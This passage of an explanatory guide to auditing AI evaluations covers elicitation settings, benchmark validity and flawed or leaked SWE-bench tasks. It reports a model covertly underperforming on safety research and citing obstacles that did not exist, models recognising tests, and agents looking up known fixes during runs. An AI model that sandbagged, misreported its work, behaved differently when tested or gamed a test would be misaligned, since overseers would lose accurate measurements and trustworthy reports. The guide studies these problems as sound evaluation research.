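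This matters most for the scaffold, which accounts for the largest single loss. In the illustration, a weaker scaffold removes 47% of the score, but part of that loss comes from the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Epoch AI's better-controlled experiment, described in the first section, changing only the scaffold changed scores by at most 15%. However, Epoch AI compared working scaffolds, and a very basic one could lower scores by more.

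Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the steps are independent, and they aren't. A scaffold helps a coding agent largely by running tools, so removing it does less harm if the model has already lost its tools. Multiplying the two losses counts some of the damage twice. The error can also go the other way. Gringras and Salahshoor note that longer reasoning can make up for a missing multi-agent scaffold, in which case removing either one alone lowers performance only a little, but removing both lowers it a lot. Without an experiment, nobody can tell whether 9.9% is too low or too high.

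A simple experiment would use one model throughout, switching off one setting at a time and then all of them together. Any difference between the combined loss and the product of the separate losses would show how much the settings interact.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known argument shows how settings can decide what a result means. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested whether reasoning models really reason, using four puzzles that could be made larger in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two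 involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on puzzles of different sizes. The models had to write out every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size where they failed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning delays the collapse but that both kinds of model have the same "fundamental limitations".

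Critics quickly objected to the set-up. Their simplest objection was that some answers were too long for the models to write. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which would come to about 164,000 tokens at five tokens a move, and none of the models in the study could write an answer that long in the required format. Even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can write only 128,000 tokens in one answer, according to Finance.ua's launch report, *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*.

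A more embarrassing objection is that the larger River Crossing puzzles have no solution, because the boat is too small to get everyone across under the rules. The evaluation still gave the models a score of zero for not solving them.

The shrinking reasoning also has an ordinary explanation, at least for the Tower of Hanoi. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the full list of moves was too long to work out by hand, describe the correct general method, and then give a wrong answer without working through the moves. The scoring program recorded only the wrong answer.

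*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) concluded that the results don't support claims about fundamental limits on reasoning. It recommended checking that puzzles are solvable, separating reasoning from limits on output, and accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves. Models of the time could easily write that program. (The acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, which is unusual but has no bearing on how many moves fifteen disks take.)

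All-or-nothing scoring makes a collapse in accuracy look more sudden than it is. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, however many disks there are, and its mistakes are independent. It would solve the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time.

The original study can be defended. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about LLMs, argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to reliably write out the solution for eight disks, which takes only 255 moves. Nine disks take 511, about a sixty-fourth of the number for fifteen, so a hard limit on output length is unlikely to explain failures at that size. Writing a program that solves the puzzle is also a different ability from carrying out its steps, and a model may just remember a program,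 because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which does have a short solution.

The evidence supports a narrower finding, that several models from 2025, working without tools, couldn't reliably write out long, exact sequences of moves, and that reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles but not on the smallest. The large River Crossing results should be discarded. The failures with checkers and blocks still count as measurements, although the same kinds of problem could have caused them. The evidence doesn't support the claim about fundamental limits, because the researchers changed the size of the puzzles without also testing whether tools or a different answer format would remove the collapse.

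An auditor could have found the two biggest problems without running a model, by multiplying the number of moves by the tokens per move and checking whether each puzzle had a solution. Finding the third would have required reading some of the models' answers. Readers can do this when a paper publishes its transcripts, which is a good reason to trust such papers more.

### When the model does less than it can

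The testers control all the settings described so far. But a model's training can lead it to do less work on some tasks than it could, and the testers may not notice. OpenAI described such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety projects or reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days, then moved quickly once the team switched to another model.

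IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes a study that gave models pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. Only the variable names, function names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on AI capabilities. The study used a hidden list of items to measure how much of the work each model completed. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

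The researchers then removed different kinds of runs to see where the 6-point gap came from. The gap was still 5 points without open refusals, and 4.7 points when they also removed runs in which the model explicitly decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when they removed every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

This links the gap to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that the doubt caused it, because the most sensitive tasks may have produced both the doubts and the poor work. An added instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which points the same way. OpenAI's simplest hypothesis is excessive caution, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to hide abilities or obstruct safety research. OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning.

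The study covers one set of coding tasks and gives no reason to subtract six points from other scores. In daily use at OpenAI, the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. Mowshowitz notes that these rates are lower bounds, because much of the gap in the experiment came from runs where the reasoning stated no such decision.

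The finding matters most in fields where a model might treat a legitimate task as dangerous, such as computer security, virology or AI safety. Evaluations in these fields should count refusals separately from wrong answers and ideally repeat the same task with a neutral description. If an evaluation does neither, a low score is weak evidence about what the model could do.

Another complication is that models increasingly show signs of recognising tests. In a study of o3 and newer models, OpenAI researchers found that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen became more common during training, in both capability evaluations and alignment tests. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought this made its own tests of the model less informative. The trend seems to be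 continuing, as the system card for the next version, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model may act differently when a task looks like a test. This is mainly a worry for tests of behaviour, where a model may act better because it is being watched. It could also raise or lower capability scores. A model might work more carefully on a test than for an ordinary user, aim at whatever the grader rewards, or hold back on a task that looks like a test of dangerous abilities. An auditor can note the problem but has no sensible way to correct for it.

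### Scores that ordinary users won't see

A score obtained through strong elicitation may describe a system that few people can use. Finance.ua reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym. OpenAI measured both with the model's safeguards off. The public version refuses to write working exploits, and security specialists have to apply for wider access. The scores are therefore useful for estimating what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but they are a poor guide to what a normal subscriber would get.

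Heavy tuning creates a similar gap, even without safeguards. A company or research team can spend weeks on the prompt and scaffold, then pay for high reasoning effort and many attempts. The final score may be real, but a teacher who types one question into a free app may not get results that good.

Outsiders often can't tell how much of this went on. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores after first publishing them, and suggested that rerunning the tests could explain the change. One coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, which hardly matters. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, made a more serious complaint. They told Fortune that the system card gave almost no detail about one of OpenAI's internal tests, not even the number of questions.

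The best solution is often to report results from two set-ups. Suppose the hospital team found that its model got 52 cases right when nurses used it in the ordinary way, and 74 with reasoning on and access to medical references. The elicitation gap would be 22 points. The hospital could expect the lower score if it changed nothing, but the higher score would suggest that it should change the set-up before giving up on the model. A paper that reported only one score could lead readers to underestimate what the model can do or overestimate how well it works in ordinary use.

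### Reporting checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor's answer to missing details is VERSIO-AI, the 13-item checklist that the previous section introduced. They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of three core items:

- the exact model version, using the company's own identifier;
- the "capability frame", meaning whether the paper is about the frontier, a product in use or a particular tier of model, which has to fit the model tested;
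- whether reasoning mode was on, if the model has one.

Two sentences are usually enough to report which model was tested, how it was set up and why it was chosen. In the first, the hospital team could have given the identifier for Claude Haiku 4.5 and said that it ran the model with reasoning off. In the second, it could have said that it chose this model because the hospital can afford to run it, and that the results don't describe the best AI available. The second sentence would have ruled out the conclusion that AI cannot diagnose.

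The three items are a sensible minimum, but they leave out the test date, which readers need to work out what the frontier was. Gringras and Salahshoor's separate specification for VERSIO-AI does base rejection on the model version and the test date, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled this rule with the three-item one. Tools, scaffold and prompt are on the full list but not among the three core items, so a paper could pass the first screen without reporting most of its set-up.

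Older checklists mostly cover other kinds of study. CONSORT-AI is for clinical trials of AI, and STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 sub-items for clinical prediction models. REFORMS has 32 items for any science that uses machine learning. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these deals properly with how researchers set up an off-the-shelf model, and they would prefer their items to be added to existing checklists. The gap is real but somewhat narrower than they suggest, because MI-CLEAR-LLM, a medical checklist used by Ko and colleagues, already covers the model version, query date, exact prompt, randomness and web access.

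New checklists for reporting AI evaluations keep appearing. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* presents one that a group of researchers agreed on for their field. STREAM covers companies' own reports, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares it with recent reports on chemical and biological risks. Canada's innovation department (ISED) argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should disclose enough for others to interpret their results and, where feasible, repeat the work. With so many lists, an author could reasonably wonder which to follow. This supports the case for adding a few items to the lists that journals already use.

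It is unclear whether any of these lists improves practice. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate the effect of VERSIO-AI or of the older lists, and their data provide only weak, mixed evidence. Medicine has more reporting guidelines than the other fields they studied, and its papers give the test date far more often than coding papers do. But only 1.28% of medical papers reported every setting that applied, compared with 2.42% of coding papers.

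The auditors plan to repeat the audit in the second quarter of 2028 and acknowledge that linking any change in disclosure to the VERSIO-AI checklist would need a separate study. Full disclosure was already rising before the checklist came out, so a further rise by 2028 wouldn't show that it had worked. A journal could test this better by requiring the core items from a randomly chosen half of its submissions and comparing the two groups of papers.

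## Asking whether the test measures what its name says

A paper can name its model, report every setting and still reach a wrong conclusion if its benchmark doesn't measure the ability the paper says it does. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about that ability. The term comes from psychology, where researchers also study things they can't observe directly, such as personality. The same benchmark can be valid for one conclusion and not for another.

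### Four parts of validity

*Content validity* is the extent to which a test's tasks cover the whole ability named. The coding test SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in well-known code, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can build new features or work in other programming languages.

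*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts performance elsewhere, usually in real use. In the Oxford health-advice trial, high scores on medical exam questions didn't predict how well three models would help the public. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that predictive validity should come first, because people evaluate a system to know how it will perform once they rely on it.

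A benchmark has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same ability. Two tests of social bias, for example, should rank models in roughly the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly.

*Discriminant validity* requires a benchmark's scores to agree less with tests of other things than with tests of the same thing. BBQ is a test of social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score ranked models more the way reasoning tests do than the way other bias tests do. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in companies' recent model releases. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

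### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully benchmark authors deal with validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 benchmarks and recorded how each one defined, tested and scored the phenomenon it was meant to measure.

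Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example. Contested definitions therefore appear in about 37% of all the articles, and about a fifth of the articles gave no definition. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, describes this differently, saying that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. But an author can define a contested term clearly, and readers can then check whether the tasks fit the definition.

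Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. Many used invented ones, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. A benchmark can still be valid if its authors never argued that it was.

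The review covers papers only up to 2024. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, so it may not describe the tests now in the news. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate, so the review's percentages are approximate even though they are reported to decimal places.

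### How to audit a benchmark

A reader can check a single benchmark in four steps:

1. Write down the ability named in the paper's conclusion.
2. Work through a few questions by hand and list everything else they demand, such as background knowledge, arithmetic or a particular answer format.
3. Find out how the authors chose the questions.
4. Think of another explanation for the score, and look for a result that could tell the two explanations apart.

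For example, "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" describes GSM8K, the set of school maths problems from the first section, as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. A reader checking GSM8K would therefore write down informal reasoning as the ability it is meant to measure.

The problem about Beth's cookies also requires the model to understand a short story, know that a dozen is twelve, multiply, divide and give the answer in a form the scoring program accepts. A wrong answer could come from failing at any of these. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 4 × 24 ÷ 16, and having the scoring program calculate the result, so that an arithmetic slip isn't mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

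People wrote GSM8K's questions from a varied set of starting prompts, and other people checked them. This is better than reusing a human exam. For example, AIME, an American maths contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on AIME may still fail when the numbers are larger. Adding reworded versions of each question could improve GSM8K, since small changes in wording can make models answer incorrectly.

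An obvious rival explanation for a high score is that the model saw the problems, or very similar ones, in training. Researchers can test this by giving the model new problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which scores dropped significantly on such problems, and conclude that leaked questions have probably raised GSM8K scores over time. (The next section covers how to check for leaks.) A high score is therefore decent evidence that a model can solve familiar kinds of school problem, but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general.

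Low scores need a rival explanation too, such as the answer-format problems described in the previous section.

### Exams made for people

Many benchmarks take their questions from human exams. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has usually also learned to examine patients and notice when something is wrong, so the exam doesn't have to test all of this. But a model that passes the same exam may lack those other skills.

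In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, based on a NeurIPS 2025 keynote, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that tests designed for people assume the test-taker works roughly as people do. But a language model can memorise far more than a person can, piece an answer together from similar questions, or exploit accidental patterns in the test.

Mitchell compares this with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop. A test can also hide an ability by requiring a different one. Burden points out that a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because dogs can't read.

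Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested the argument on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" An earlier study had found that GPT-3 did about as well as people or better on several tests of analogy, including this one. Mitchell and Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

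Mitchell's group also studied ConceptARC, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They asked OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in their version of the puzzle, which people never saw. When the models worked from images instead, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong, for example because they misjudged its size.

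These experiments show that accuracy alone can overstate or understate a model's ability. They don't establish Mitchell's broader claim that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. In ConceptARC, most of the models' correct answers came with the right rule, and people also failed to give the right rule about one time in ten. The letter puzzles were tested on GPT-3 and later GPT models that are now old. Both experiments compared puzzles with other puzzles, so neither measured performance in real work.

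### Measuring validity with statistics

A model's score on one benchmark is a good guide to its score on others, which would not be the case if high scores came mostly from tricks that work on one test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks. Among the 96 model set-ups with a score on every benchmark, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the models identically.

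Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data come from the same leaderboard, so it adds less evidence than an independent study would. A single scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index works as well as it does partly because one factor explains so much of the shared variation.

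Four of Zhu's benchmarks were "economic" tests, meant to represent paid professional work, but they didn't form a separate factor. Zhu also hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors generally predicted the scores slightly better than one, but one factor did better with some prediction methods. So the economic tests mostly measure the same general ability as the academic ones, though a single number probably doesn't capture everything.

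A strong correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both grow with age. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor, because newer models tend to be better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a similar problem in an older collection of models, where the main factor largely reflected the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from ability, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method.

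The same problem affects Desai and colleagues' comparison of 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability tests often agreed as closely with tests of a different ability as with tests of the same one. But the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range would make almost any two capability tests agree. The weak agreement among safety tests is harder to explain away. It may mean that some tests are poor, or that their authors mean different things by words like "bias". Sometimes tests with the same answer format agreed more closely than tests of the same concept.

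Some proposed standards for discriminant validity are too strict for data like these. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) asks researchers to check that reasoning scores are *uncorrelated* with distinct abilities such as social intelligence. If every pair of tests is correlated, almost any reasoning benchmark would fail. Desai and colleagues more realistically require a weaker correlation.

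A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is good evidence that a model is strong in general, but much weaker evidence that it has a separate reasoning ability. The labels on safety benchmarks are less reliable, so the questions themselves are worth reading.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Predicting one benchmark from another still doesn't show how a model will do at work. Software offers a good way to check, because many projects already have maintainers who review each proposed change, called a pull request, and either merge it into the code or send it back.

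METR, a research group that tests AI agents, compared these decisions with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to decide whether a change fixes the bug (METR, 2026). METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. It did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

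The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

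A passing score therefore overstated how often the code was ready to use. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

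Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to score this kind of acceptability directly. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that maintainers write the tasks and decide what a change must do to be acceptable. Some of their requirements are "blockers", and a change that fails one scores zero. The checks include automatic tests, limits on which files the agent may alter, and a language model that grades the style. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the original faulty code, because tests that pass on it would have missed the bug.

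One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass the code. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split. The maintainer had made this a blocker. Another maintainer might have let it through, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is "inherently subjective".

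Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, more projects and 43% more blockers per task. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that a bug described in one place also occurs in another. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The score also gives partial marks for quality, so the share of Opus 5.5's changes that passed every blocker, and so were fit to merge, must be at least 45.5% and could be higher.

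One reason to be cautious about FrontierCode is that Cognition tests its own model, SWE-2, on it, although SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models compared when the new version of the benchmark came out. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, which stops outsiders from auditing them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that different models ran in different scaffolds in the previous version, so its scores compared combinations of model and scaffold. It would be useful to show maintainers a sample of graded changes, as METR did, and see whether they would merge the ones that passed.

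Merge decisions are also imperfect evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse. Good changes can go unmerged, too. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes involving AI agents, of which maintainers merged 65%. Of those they closed without merging, 22.1% were unnecessary because another change had already solved the problem.

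Choosing more relevant tasks can also bring a test closer to real work. The software company Snowflake built a test from 65 changes that its own engineers had made, mostly to a huge Java and C++ codebase. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. Agents succeeded in 80% of attempts on changes in Java alone, but only 55% on changes that involved both languages. A benchmark made only of Python projects could not have shown that difference. But Snowflake, like SWE-bench, grades the work with automatic tests, so some of those 62 solutions might not pass a review.

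### The cost of realistic tests

Realistic tests take much more work to build. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, and the first version had 150 tasks. That comes to at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

Some benchmarks are expensive to run. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. One run on a single task took 19 days and cost $2,600, while coding benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. At such prices, evaluators can afford fewer tasks and repeats, and the model may be out of date by the time they publish.

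Narrow benchmarks are still useful. They are quick to rerun on a new model, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that they can help explain why an agent fails at a larger task. Epoch AI also suggests using settings where experts already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Evaluators then don't need to invent a marking scheme, but the contest is held only once a year, and new models are released much more often.

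## Checking the questions, the answer key and leaked test items

Even a benchmark with well-chosen tasks can give wrong scores if some questions have no fair answer, the answer key contains mistakes, or the model has seen the answers before. Researchers have documented all three faults in unusual detail in SWE-bench, the test made of real software problems.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

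Academic researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. In each task, a model gets a bug report and a software project's code, and has to fix the problem. The answer key is a set of automatic tests from the project itself, which the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model has to pass all of them.

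Programmers write such tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that also solve the problem. In one task, a user complained that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a certain setting. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test required a warning in the exact words they had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't read. A model that made the setting work instead would fail.

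OpenAI and the benchmark's creators tried to remove such tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three people looked at each task, and one serious objection was enough to reject it. This process removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the rest, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the old benchmark. Easier tasks may account for part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, because the faulty tasks had made the old benchmark understate the model's ability.

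### The first audit

By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

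That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. The best model was already within three points of that score, so the benchmark could measure little further progress.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a good solution doesn't need. One of these tasks, pylint-4551, is to change the diagrams that a code-checking tool draws. The tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the task description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately.

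In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the description left out. For example, the task sympy-18199 comes from a mathematics library whose programmers had fixed three problems together. The description covers only one of them, so models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 84% ceiling is less certain than it looks. Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, that 5–10% of tasks were faulty. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. OpenAI's audit covered more tasks with more reviewers, so its figure probably deserves more weight. But the estimates may differ partly because the two groups had different views on how much a good programmer should be able to guess.

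Both audits also covered only tasks that models tended to fail, which is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict but misses most tests that are too lax. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues (2025), which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes.

### How to detect leaked answers

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's audit had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning correctly noted that Django might have added this setting around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes.

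Passing an impossible task is therefore a warning sign of *contamination*, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Such passes also make a score harder to compare with the ceiling. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. It has solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. Its official score of 80% understates how often it passes sound tasks, even though part of that score came from memory. Memory may have helped with the sound tasks too, but this calculation can't show by how much.

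OpenAI also looked for leaks directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the official fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized about the task. Other models rated how much was reproduced and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all produced fixes or task descriptions that could only have come from training. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

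If a model can recite the fix for a task, that is strong evidence that it saw the task in training. Reciting the fix doesn't show how many points the exposure added, and OpenAI gave examples but not the share of tasks affected. A model that can't recite the fix may still have seen the task, since a model can learn something from a text without being able to repeat it.

A better way to measure the effect of leaked questions on scores is to write new ones, as researchers did with maths problems to check GSM8K. It takes less work to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, but the newer tasks may also be easier or harder. Brand and Denain mention a related benchmark on which a model did better on tasks from after its cutoff, though the sample was small.

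Some researchers use "leak" more loosely, for a bug report that already suggests the solution. An early audit of SWE-bench counted such reports as a serious flaw. Brand and Denain disagree, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix. They seem right, as long as a paper that uses SWE-bench draws its conclusion about fixing bugs with that kind of help.

### The second audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its tasks need larger code changes, and much of its code has licences that discourage companies from training on it. OpenAI's leak test found fewer and milder leaks in it than in SWE-bench Verified. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% in the first results to 80.3% within eight months.

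OpenAI also audited this benchmark, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to 8 July 2026. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark less than five months earlier, but withdrew the recommendation.

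If 219 of the 731 tasks (30%) are broken, 512 are sound. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

It could do this partly because the "broken" tasks include some whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes, as well as some whose tests reject good solutions. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents did so in about 30 (4.1%). Both counts are below 75, so the model probably also passed some of the overly strict tests. It could have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the fix from training, or found the fix while working.

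### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent can sometimes find the answer during the test. Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes with a copy of a project's files, and some copies included the project's later history, which contained the official fix. An agent with internet access could also find the fix online.

The coding company Cursor measured how often this happened. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed, and found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

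Copied fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but blocking access to the answers lowered the score by only 14. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, perhaps with some help from memory. The 14-point drop is therefore a better estimate than the 55 points of how much access to the answers raised the score.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks for passes that the agent hadn't earned, and found large differences between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers compared models from the same company on tasks that all of them had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 had cheated on 24% of these tasks and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. Rates were lower for later models, at 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

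This drop doesn't establish that the newest models are more honest. Luo and colleagues used existing runs in which access to the history and the internet varied, and they caution that a change in access could explain part of the drop. The comparison also leaves out tasks that a model fails once it stops copying, though for Fable 5.1 they found that this explained only about 7 points of the drop.

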